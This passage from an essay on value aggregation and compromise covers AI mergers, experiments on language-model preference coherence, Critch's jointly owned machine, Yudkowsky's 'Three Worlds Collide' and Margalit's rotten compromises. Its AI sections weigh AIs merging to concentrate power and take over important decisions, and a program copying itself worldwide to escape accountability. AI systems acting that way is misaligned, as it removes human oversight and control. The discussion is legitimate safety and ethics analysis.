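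Defenders of merging have several replies. An AI that redesigns itself might choose an explicit utility function, because this would make its values less likely to drift and harder for others to manipulate. Alternatively, two AIs might find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If most AIs couldn't separate these parts from the rest, the few that could might gain an advantage by merging with each other.

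The more important reply is that AIs can merge without having utility functions. They could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. Dai originally proposed that the two AIs build a third whose aim is set by a formula, but they could instead use a training programme that both approve.

Parents can supervise an upbringing closely and still be surprised by what the child wants, which makes the comparison with children less reassuring. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found unexpected preferences in language models too. They gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them carry out, or at least begin, the ones they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also strongly preferred questions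 that invited abstract reflection to questions that real people had asked. Neither preference is an obvious result of training a helpful assistant. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models from before that training, so they couldn't trace where the preferences came from. Two AIs could likewise agree on every part of their successor's training and still produce one with preferences that neither had chosen.

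Simple aims are easier to combine than complicated ones. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, partly because the interests of two ruling families stood in for the much messier interests of their subjects. Similarly, an AI that wants only paperclips would be easier to merge with than one with complicated values. AIs with complicated values, and humans too, might therefore face pressure to simplify their values so that they could join a powerful merger, perhaps before they had worked out what those values were.

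### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Experiments can help show whether present AI systems have anything like a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, repeated the questions with the order reversed, and fitted a utility function to the model's answers.

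They looked in particular for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent such preferences, because A would need a higher number than itself. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected value. The researchers could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. This gives some support to the idea that a network's values might be located inside it.

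Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that this overstates how coherent the models are. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, the three researchers took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sets and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement over the same alternative as the statement improves. On average, the models met this condition in only 59.5 per cent of the sequences, each of which compared one set with one alternative. The best model met it in 80.1 per cent.

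The test is strict, since a dip of one choice in twenty fails a whole sequence, and most of the sequences did rise overall. But when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. They could recognise an improvement and still fail to weigh it consistently against something else. An agent like that would struggle to judge whether a proposed successor was better for it than no deal.

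The two studies also disagree about whether more capable models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that the mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than the full-sized one, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4, but at least one other model did worse with it. Wang and colleagues agree with Mazeika's group, because more capable models in their experiment had fewer cycles when choosing between questions. However, some of the weaker models strongly favored either the first option listed or the second. Excluding the models that did this most weakened the link with capability for questions and left no clear link for work tasks.

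Other experiments have also found that models respond to details that should make no difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models can be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still be swayed by an option's position on the menu. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem. They chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time under the first description and 68.8 per cent under the second.

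A merger, like a lottery, requires meaningful numerical scores, not just a consistent ranking. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined numerical judgements from six models and found that no model's answers to different kinds of question fit a single utility function measured in dollars. The inconsistencies were sometimes large enough to change which offer ranked higher. If two such models had to report their utilities before merging, the terms of the merger could depend on the wording of the questions.

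A model's preferences might also be consistent but have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions correctly predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low.

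Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the better outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models writing the entries were asked directly to try harder, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8 per cent of the time, so the writers were able to do better. The writers also produced worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so they did not simply ignore the prize.

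This matters because the paperclip AI's reason for giving up its separate existence is that it will do whatever produces more paperclips. A model that ranks outcomes consistently but doesn't work harder for the ones it prefers has no such reason. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open-ended questions, so their preferences carry over to some decisions. Present models seem to have preferences structured enough to measure, but a contract to merge two of them would have to rely on numbers that change with the wording of the questions.

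Mazeika's group also found that models' utilities became more alike as the models got larger. If this continued, future AIs might easily agree on a successor but gain little from building one, because trade and merging both depend on differences in utilities.

### How gradually AIs might learn to merge

Even if future AIs have clear aims, they may learn to coordinate only gradually. Present systems can't merge in Dai's sense. Engineers routinely combine two models by doing arithmetic on their weights, but the models don't negotiate over the result. If coordination improves gradually, power should also become concentrated gradually, and people could notice and respond before it went too far. On this view, AIs will probably take over most important decisions while they are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. Even strong agents would then often do better through law and trade than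 through war, and a few that coordinated unusually well would not necessarily make the legal system collapse.

Gradual progress can still end with AIs that act as one agent, which is the usual answer to the objection. But the objection is about whether they would reach that point before or after they became powerful in other ways, and this answer doesn't settle that.

Greater intelligence might also make some kinds of coordination harder. A person who breaks an agreement has a body that the police can find, while a program may be able to copy itself to machines anywhere in the world. AIs could also have more varied aims and ways of thinking than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Joint construction is meant to overcome this distrust, but each side would still need a way to know that the other had not left a copy behind.

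## One machine for two owners who disagree about the facts

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs agreed about the odds of a war and what each region could produce, and differed only in what they wanted. Most parties who share a machine will also disagree about facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build or buy one machine to act for both. They might be a couple with a household robot, or two nations sharing an AI system. Critch hopes to make joint ownership attractive enough that such nations would choose it over racing to build separate systems, and asks how far the machine should favour each owner as it learns more about the world.

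### Harsanyi's theorem

If the owners agree about the facts, the usual answer comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions:

- Each party prefers whatever has the higher expected utility, and all parties use the same probabilities.
- The joint agent also maximises expected utility, using those probabilities.
- Whenever every party is indifferent between two options, so is the joint agent.

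The joint agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' own, plus a constant. In the notation of Mongin (1994), for two parties,

*U* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + *b*

If the joint agent also prefers any option that is better for one party and no worse for the other, both weights can be positive.

To see why, suppose a machine can give Alice 10 and Bob 0, Alice 0 and Bob 10, or 5 to each. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between a certain 5 and a coin toss between 10 and 0, so the machine must be indifferent too. Its score for "5 each" must then be exactly halfway between its scores for the two lopsided results. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum meets all of these requirements. A product does not meet them, which is why the AIs' successor could turn down a gamble that both of them wanted. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*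 (2025) shows that a machine that nearly respects unanimity will still behave nearly like one that maximizes a weighted sum.

### No neutral scale

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If Alice multiplied all her utilities by ten, which would leave her preferences unchanged, the machine would have to divide her weight by ten to behave as before. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has chosen a scale for each owner's utilities.

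One obvious proposal is to score each party's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, but the result depends on which outcomes we include. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example about five children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we include only these two plans, each of the four scores the extra toy as 1 and the fifth scores the cure as 1, so the plan that lets the fifth child die wins by 4 to 1. If we also include outcomes that are possible but not on offer, such as each child's own death, the extra toy adds very little to a child's score and the plan with the cure wins.

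Peitler and Schlag show that each method follows from its own set of plausible conditions. The wider scale gives the better answer in the kindergarten case, but it isn't neutral either. A party with one extreme fear would have less say over everything else, because that fear would take up most of the range between 0 and 1.

Money doesn't provide a neutral scale either. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price leaves consumers $11,250 better off in total. But if each group's scale runs from 0 for buying nothing to 1 for buying at cost, and the groups are equally large, separate prices score 0.50 and the single price scores 0.39.

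Two owners can avoid this problem by negotiating over what the machine will do and working out the weights afterwards. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same result whatever scale is used for each owner's utility. The problem is harder for a designer or arbitrator who wants to treat both owners equally without asking what each could get by refusing a deal.

### A bet over a cake

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Their robot will have one cake to share out, and rain won't affect how much either of them enjoys it. (In Critch's version, they disagree about whether the cake will look red or green to the robot.) Let a whole cake be worth 1 to each of them and half a cake 0.5. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it rains and to Bob if it stays dry, each expects 0.9, compared with 0.5 from an equal division.

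Dai had suggested in passing that merged AIs average both their beliefs and their utilities. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) derives a rule of this kind from axioms, with every party's utilities scaled to the same range. A robot that followed it would put the chance of rain at 50 per cent and score both the bet and the equal division at 0.5. It could therefore give each owner half, which both consider much worse than the bet.

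With Critch's figures, the averaging robot does worse still. He makes half a cake worth 20 and a whole cake worth 30, so each owner expects 27 from the bet and 20 from an equal division. The averaging robot scores an equal division at 20 and giving the whole cake to one person at 15, so it always cuts the cake in half.

Choosing different fixed weights doesn't help. The robot will give Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds, give it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and divide it if her weight is in between, whatever the weather. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it is indifferent between two of these options and could choose between them based on the weather, but one owner would still never get more than half.

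### How the weights shift

Before the robot starts work, the owners have to choose a plan that specifies what it will do after anything it might observe. They can also toss a coin between two plans. Imagine plotting each plan as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs on one axis and Bob's by his on the other. Coin tosses fill in the straight line between any two points, so the region of possible plans has no dents. If a plan lies on the frontier, the region's upper right edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region there without cutting through it. The plan therefore maximises

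*w*₁·E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂·E₂[*U*₂]

for some pair of weights that are not negative. E₁ is an average that uses Alice's probabilities, and E₂ is one that uses Bob's.

Each expected utility is a sum over everything the robot might observe. For each possible observation *h*, the total contains the term

*w*₁·P₁(*h*)·E₁[*U*₁ given *h*] + *w*₂·P₂(*h*)·E₂[*U*₂ given *h*]

where P₁(*h*) and P₂(*h*) are the probabilities Alice and Bob had given to *h*. The robot can decide separately what to do after each observation, so it should maximise this term for whichever *h* it sees. Each owner's weight is now their starting weight multiplied by the probability they had given to what happened. If the owners always agree on the probabilities, these have no effect on the choice, and Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough.

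Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and it rains. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for an equal division, so the machine gives it to her.

Bob can recover his influence by making better predictions later. In the table, a new cake arrives every day, and from the second day on, Alice puts the chance of fog at 20 per cent and Bob at 60 per cent.

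| Day | Weather | Probability given by Alice, Bob | New weights for Alice, Bob | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 90%, 10% | 0.90, 0.10 | All to Alice |
| 2 | Fog | 20%, 60% | 0.75, 0.25 | All to Alice |
| 3 | Fog | 20%, 60% | 0.50, 0.50 | Half each |
| 4 | Fog | 20%, 60% | 0.25, 0.75 | All to Bob |

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but here it also changes how much each owner's wishes count. The robot behaves as if it were unsure which of Alice and Bob is right about both the facts and what is worth doing. Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked this way might feel that they were discovering the answers to moral questions by observing the world.

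Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. One owner wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. On a lake where nothing slipped, the machine headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Eight successes in a row were about six times as likely under the first owner's beliefs as under the second's. On a slippery lake, the first move failed. The first owner had thought this impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later success could have restored it.

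### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but only because they disagree about the weather. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that anyone deciding on society's behalf should give such an agreement no weight. He imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest love it and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

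Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe a duel in which each man is at least 85 per cent sure he will win. Both prefer to fight, so a rule of respecting unanimous preferences would favour the duel. The same rule would favour a race between Tomasik's two movements if both were overconfident.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two exchanges that look mathematically identical. In one, a person who prefers apples swaps fruit with a person who prefers bananas. In the other, two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. The exchanges differ because a taste in fruit can't be mistaken, whereas the two gamblers can't both have the right probability. The paper therefore proposes that a deal must also pass a further test, which is that there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it.

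A deal between an inventor who is 90 per cent sure her start-up will succeed and an investor who gives it a 30 per cent chance can pass this test. She wants to share the risk, and both would still gain if he were as confident as she is. The bet over the cake fails the test because, with Critch's figures, Alice gains only if the chance of rain is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third.

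Mongin's objection covers more cases than this test does. In another version of his story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. Mongin thinks this agreement is spurious too. If he is right, the same objection seems to apply to Victoria and Paul, who have quite different moral reasons for exchanging a diet for a donation. But their deal doesn't require them to disagree about any fact, so it passes the narrower test. That test seems the better guide to moral trade, since Mongin's broader objection would count against nearly all of it.

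### What a joint agent has to give up

Mongin also proved that an ordinary joint agent, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, can't respect every unanimous preference of parties who disagree about both facts and values, unless it copies one party's probabilities or utilities. Under a stricter version of unanimity, even copying isn't enough. Critch's machine respects the owners' unanimous preferences, but whose utility it favours has to depend on what it observes.

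*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001) instead requires the joint agent to respect unanimity only when the choice doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs. It shows that the agent can then use a weighted average of the parties' probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities, much as Dai suggested. A robot that cuts the cake in half may therefore be defensible after all, if we don't think it should honour bets.

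Averaging beliefs has a problem of its own, which Mongin illustrates with an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, and so says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers can work out that each drew white, so the total is two. Any average of their probabilities would give the wrong answer. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and points out that it affects even the restricted form of unanimity.

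Vaguer beliefs don't remove the conflict. Suppose Alice thinks 90 per cent is the most plausible chance of rain but takes anything above 40 per cent seriously, while Bob favours 10 per cent but takes anything below 60 per cent seriously. Their ranges overlap, but Nakamura (2025) proves in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that overlap isn't enough for a joint view when people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. A planner who respects unanimity has to ignore somebody unless there is one set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible, and even a slight difference causes the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds that agreement can be spurious even between two politicians who take the same range of probabilities seriously.

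### Should the owners be allowed to bet?

One reply to Mongin is that Alice and Bob are choosing a machine for themselves, not asking anyone to decide on society's behalf. If the machine doesn't carry out a deal they both want, they may each build their own. Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and doesn't think spurious agreement undermines the authority of democratic decisions. The reply is good when only the owners are affected, but weaker when two governments bet control of a powerful machine on a forecast, because their citizens will also bear the loss.

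Critch also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. This excludes cases like the urn, where each person would change their mind on hearing the other's answer. But real owners would seldom have finished learning from each other. Critch suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows, which would often be wiser than betting against him. Whatever the true chance of rain, at least one of them would do better on average with half the cake than with the bet. If the chance is 50 per cent, both would, since the bet is worth only 15 to each.

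### Would the loser keep the deal?

Suppose it rains and the robot hands Alice the whole cake. Bob agreed to this when he expected dry weather, but he would now do better to dismantle the robot. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, say that contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties "remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets are settled. Desai and colleagues tracked what each owner on the frozen lake would expect from the machine as it moved. The owner who wanted goal 2 expected much less when it turned away, and the expectations of the owner who wanted goal 1 collapsed at the first slip. They warn that parties in this position "may be tempted to end cooperation".

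Small differences in forecasting also compound. If Alice gives 60 per cent to what actually happens each day and Bob gives it 50 per cent, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2 a day. After 30 days, Bob's share of the total weight has fallen from a half to about 0.4 per cent. At the start, each owner expects the other to lose influence, so neither has much reason to ask for protection. Each has a reason to interfere with what the machine observes, since if the bet is about what the robot's camera sees, Alice can win it by spraying water on the lens.

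The AIs in Dai's merger shut down, but a couple or two nations would still exist after the bet, perhaps with enough power to damage the machine or seize part of what it controls. They could make a smaller bet, in which the winner gets three-quarters of the cake and the loser a quarter. If the value of cake is proportional to its size, each would expect 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. This is less than the 0.9 they expect from the full bet, but more than the 0.5 from an equal division. A loser who could get only a fifth of the cake by fighting would do better to keep the deal.

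## A merger that one side does not want: "Three Worlds Collide"

Alice and Bob both wanted their robot, at least before it handed out the cake. *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for his warnings about AI, describes a merger that one party would rather avoid. A human starship meets two alien species within about a day. The humans find one species monstrous, while the other is far more powerful than humanity and finds human life hard to bear.

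The humans call the first species the Babyeaters. Its parents have hundreds of children and eat nearly all of them when the children are old enough to talk, play and run away. A child's brain takes about a month to die in the parent's stomach. The custom began when food was scarce. The Babyeaters could now alter themselves to have one child at a time, but they regard the killing as a holy sacrifice, and their word for "good" means eating children.

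The Superhappies have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they feel other creatures' suffering as their own. The crew estimate that the Superhappies think at least fifteen times as fast as humans. Akon, who commands the human ship, has no hope of resisting them by force.

### The offer and the two endings

The Superhappies propose to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species", with compensation for every change.

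| Species | What it would change | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat children only before they become conscious | Two other species that also eat infants |
| Humans | Give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious | Superhappies who make art and jokes that humans enjoy; a new form of intimacy |
| Superhappies | Have and eat extra infants in the same way; seek more complex pleasures | Neighbours who no longer suffer |

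Babyeater children would still flee and scream, but they would not be aware of it. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse the change and plan to impose it on them. The Superhappies hope humans will be more reasonable.

The terms are surprisingly generous. Tomasik expects compromises to favour whoever has more power, but Akon believes the Superhappies would have offered the same deal if they had been the weaker side. Akon also notices that his own crew never thought of compensating the Babyeaters when they discussed what to do about them.

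In the first ending, Akon accepts. A quarter of his crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and on Earth many parents kill their children too. Akon boards an alien ship, terrified of becoming someone else, and lives happily ever after. In the second ending, an adviser called the Confessor, whose role forbids him to lead, knocks Akon out and takes command. The crew fly back to Huygens, a human world of fifteen billion people, and make its star explode, which destroys the only route to Earth. Fewer than a tenth of the planet's children have time to escape. In either ending, the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters and rescue the Babyeater children.

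Yudkowsky called these the Normal Ending and the True Ending. In the discussion below *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that contains the offer, he said that the second ending would become the True Ending only if a reader suggested it in time. The All The Tropes wiki page *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* reports that many readers prefer the ending in which humanity merges.

### Better together or apart?

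Humans have to judge the merger by their current values. The Superhappies could truthfully promise that humans would be glad of the change afterwards, but this gives humans no reason to accept, because people whose values had changed would approve of the new ones whatever they were.

*Babyeater's Dilemma*, a post inspired by the story, gives figures for such a judgement. It describes ten kinds of civilisation. Each has a strategy that scores 10 by its own values and 1 by anyone else's, and all can use a compromise strategy that scores 3 by everyone's. Suppose there is one civilisation of each kind, and each cares about what happens on every world as much as on its own. If they all follow their own strategies, each scores 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. If they all adopt the compromise, each scores 10 × 3 = 30.

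With only three civilisations, separation is better on the same figures. It gives each civilisation 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, while the compromise gives each 9. Merging would be better only if the compromise scored more than 4 on each world. That may well be possible, since three sets of values should be easier to combine than ten, but a fair procedure doesn't guarantee it.

The humans also have less to gain than it seems. They care deeply about the Babyeater children, but the Superhappies will rescue them whether or not humans agree to change, so the rescue isn't a benefit of the deal. The remaining benefits are the art, the jokes, the new intimacy and the end of pain. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* objected that the art and jokes are worth almost nothing compared with humanity's identity. Many people would count an end to pain as a large gain, though, and Akon remarks that he has gone whole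 hours without being in pain and it wasn't that bad.

### A no-deal outcome that the stronger side chooses

If the humans refuse, the Superhappies will probably change them by force. Accepting may therefore be better for the humans than refusing but worse than being left alone, as it was for the weaker side in the paperclip-lovers' feud.

The Superhappies want to end human suffering and would do so even if humans had nothing to concede, so they aren't making a threat in the strict sense. The man who offered to spare his rabbit for $50,000 was making one, because he wanted the money and would have had no reason to make his announcement if nobody could pay. The distinction makes little difference to the humans, since they can't choose to go on as they are.

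In *Indecent Compromise*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) argues that we should judge coercion from the victim's point of view, because a threat works only if the victim understands it as one. He applies this test to the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, never claimed to have been coerced, so for Britain the agreement was a genuine compromise. Akon might not count as coerced either, since he thinks the Superhappies are fair-minded. His pilot, who shouts that they must not allow the merger, certainly would. But the test can mislead if we apply it only to the person who signs. The Czechoslovak diplomats were not in the room at Munich, and almost nobody on Earth knew that Akon was negotiating.

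The Superhappies could have left humans alone. Their spokeswoman says that if they met a species whose suffering they could not cure, they would change their own empathy so that they no longer shared its pain and instead felt an urge to relieve it. They could do the same for a species that didn't want the cure. A reader of an earlier chapter, *The Super Happy People*, noticed that the spokeswoman excuses her own people from a difficult change while demanding one from humans.

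Another reader suggested that the humans could use their new weapon to win toleration. They could threaten to blow up the star where the three ships met unless the Superhappies agreed to leave humanity as it is. Destroying the star would cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, so the humans would be holding the Babyeater children hostage. The threat might not work, because the humans want those children rescued too, and the Superhappies could guess that the humans would hesitate to carry it out.

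### Integrity

Besides wanting good things to happen, people want to live by aims they recognise as their own, and to change those aims through their own experience and reflection. We can call this integrity, and it gives humans a reason to refuse the merger even if the new values are not much worse than the old ones.

A compromise can partly satisfy most values. Someone who wants a world full of art, for example, can get half as much of it. A merged aim could also give some weight to human integrity, but changing every human would destroy that integrity, so the merger would have to leave at least some humans as they are, which would be toleration. The paperclip AI didn't have this problem, because it didn't care who made the paperclips or why.

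An ordinary utility function can represent this preference. Suppose humans can get up to 60 points from love, art and comfort together, and 40 from living by their own aims. If they now get 45 from love, art and comfort and the full 40 from living by their own aims, their total is 85. A merger that raised the 45 to 60 but stopped them living by their own aims would leave them 25 points worse off, and no further art or comfort could make up the loss.

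The Superhappies would change too, but they would lose less of what they value. When Akon protests that humans chose their way of life, the spokeswoman answers that this "matters less to our values than to yours". A deal can therefore be very unequal even if every party changes by the same amount.

Some of the humans' reluctance may just be attachment to what they are used to. One way to check is to imagine humans who had never felt embarrassment, and aliens who wanted to introduce it. Few of these humans would welcome it, which suggests that embarrassment itself isn't worth much. But they would object to aliens altering their minds without permission as strongly as the humans in the story do, so that objection does not depend on habit.

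One reader wondered what would become of the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species and adjusting their values each time. If every newcomer got as much weight as the whole existing union, a founding species' original values would count for half after one merger, a quarter after two and less than a thousandth after ten. Each merger might look fair to those taking part, yet the founders might have refused the first if they had foreseen the result.

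An agent can therefore have good reason to prefer distance to a merger that looks fair. But protecting one's own integrity is a poor reason to kill other people so that nobody has to merge, so it doesn't justify the True Ending. Most of the people of Huygens die in that ending to preserve a humanity they will no longer be part of, and when their president demands nine hours to complete the evacuation, her own Confessor sedates her. Many of those who die would presumably have chosen a life without pain over death.

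### The children who did not agree

The Superhappies also make an argument that the humans find hard to answer. Humans refuse to leave the Babyeaters alone because the children never consented to their parents' customs. But human children haven't accepted any theory about the value of suffering either, and when they are hurt, they only want it to stop. Another reader of *The Super Happy People* pointed out that humans put self-determination ahead of preventing some suffering, much as the Babyeaters do with their sacrifice.

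Humans might reply that most children grow up to accept the way their parents raised them, but so do the Babyeater children who survive. The cases do differ, because nearly all Babyeater children die in agony before they can form a view, while human children usually live long enough to form one about the pain they suffered. But that difference doesn't excuse all the pain that human children suffer. Akon begins to wonder why doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger.

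A reader of *Three Worlds Decide* proposed that humans' ability to feel pain be switched off by default, with the freedom to turn it on later. This would meet much of the Superhappies' concern about children and let adults decide for themselves. It would still change human life a great deal, but it wouldn't require people to eat infants or give up the values they held as adults.

### Should the Babyeaters' values count?

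The proposed merger also gives weight to the Babyeaters' values, which is why humans would have to start eating infants. Carlsmith thinks that being nice to agents with different values includes giving their preferences some weight for their own sake, and helping them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice. But he rejects the view that morality consists only of satisfying preferences, partly because that view would require satisfying sadists' preferences too. He distinguishes values that are meaningless, such as a love of paperclips, from those that are actively evil.

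The Superhappies try to turn an evil value into a meaningless one by having the Babyeaters eat children who were never conscious, so that there is no victim. This might satisfy the Babyeaters if they cared only about the hunt and the meal. But they believe in a sacrifice, in which parents overcome their love for a child who can love them back, and a creature without consciousness may be no substitute. If a value requires a victim, giving it any weight harms the victim.

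The Babyeaters kill ten times as many children each year as there are adults, so almost any sum of everyone's interests that included the children's would forbid the custom. But that result depends on the victims outnumbering the perpetrators. With a thousand sadists and one victim, adding up preferences could favour the sadists. Leaving the perpetrators' pleasure out of the sum altogether seems right because it protects the victims in both cases.

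### Rotten compromises

People can exclude certain values from a joint aim and still make some deals with those who hold them. Margalit's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009) examines which deals are acceptable. He is open to compromise, and The New York Review of Books quotes his aim of "just a peace, rather than of a just peace". But he forbids what he calls rotten compromises, which establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. According to The Key Reporter's review, he thinks such regimes attack the shared humanity on which morality rests.

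A single clause is enough to spoil an agreement. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* cites Margalit's comparison of such a clause to a cockroach in the soup. Merged agents, by contrast, use weighted sums, in which a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm.

Munich is Margalit's main example of a rotten compromise, but his reviewers disagree about what made it rotten. Foreword Reviews says it was rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of what Chamberlain gave away. Philosophy Now says that the transfer of territory strengthened the Nazi regime and so increased its cruelty. If a compromise is rotten because of who signs it, the humans in Yudkowsky's story could not sign anything with the Babyeaters, even a treaty that saved every child. If it is rotten because of its effects, they could sign that treaty, but not a promise of toleration that secured the Babyeaters'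 power to go on as before.

Margalit's rule gives less guidance on the offer to humans, because the Superhappies want to abolish cruelty and humiliation. The humans' best objection is about integrity, and it would apply however kind their partner was.

### What refusing costs the victims

The opposing view is that those who refuse to deal avoid complicity themselves but leave the victims to suffer. Akon raises a version of this objection with his crew when they plan to blow up the star where the ships met. The explosion would save humanity from the Superhappies but let Babyeater children go on dying indefinitely, and he asks whether the human race is worth that.

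Roosevelt and Churchill made a similar judgement in the Second World War. According to The National's *Let's not make a deal*, they considered an agreement with Stalin acceptable in the fight against the greater evil of Nazi Germany. Margalit is more willing to accept this agreement than one with Hitler because he thinks Nazism denied some human beings any moral standing, while Stalin's regime was cruel without rejecting shared humanity in the same way. Such distinctions would be little comfort to someone in one of Stalin's camps, and Commonweal objects that they make his ban, which is supposed to hold "come what may", much less simple than it sounds.

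Suppose a regime kills 100 prisoners a year and will probably fall in five years, so without a deal 500 people will die. It offers to spare 90 of them each year in return for trade and recognition, which will help it survive. If it keeps its word, the deal saves lives unless it keeps the regime in power for more than fifty years. But the regime may break its word, as Hitler did when he broke the Munich Agreement within six months. If it spares the 90 for one year and then, strengthened by the trade, kills 100 a year for ten more, 1,010 people will die.

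So the consequences don't always favour dealing, and a rule like Margalit's has some practical value. Politicians who want peace are likely to overestimate how well a cruel partner will behave, and a firm rule can stop them from making a disastrous deal. But an absolute ban goes too far, because it is hard to explain to prisoners why nobody should sign a deal that would free most of them and do little to strengthen their jailers.

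Merging with a cruel partner is more dangerous than trading with one. If humans and Superhappies had merged with the Babyeaters and given full weight to the Babyeaters' present values, the joint agent would have had some reason to eat conscious children, even on worlds no Babyeater had visited. Human and Superhappy values would have had to outweigh that reason every time. A treaty that gave the Babyeaters technology or territory in exchange for sparing their children would not have given anyone a new reason to eat children.

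## Dividing the galaxies between moral views

A treaty is easier to reach when the parties have a great deal to divide and want different parts of it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, describes a treaty that would divide the galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that humanity will ever agree on what is good, and they think trade between people who disagree is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one.

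In their example, most people hold common-sense moral views and would be content with a free, prosperous and happy civilisation. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and so value a second happy galaxy as much as the first. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, about 20 billion according to Forethought's companion essay *No Easy Eutopia*. Both groups get almost everything they want. In a summary of the argument, MacAskill gives an even more lopsided version, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

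Once the groups have divided the galaxies, they leave each other alone, so the result is a form of toleration. The trade happens earlier, when they decide who gets what. Carlsmith's example of the paperclip-lovers doesn't settle who should get galaxies that nobody owns. In this division, each region goes to whichever group has the most use for it.

### Satiable and linear values

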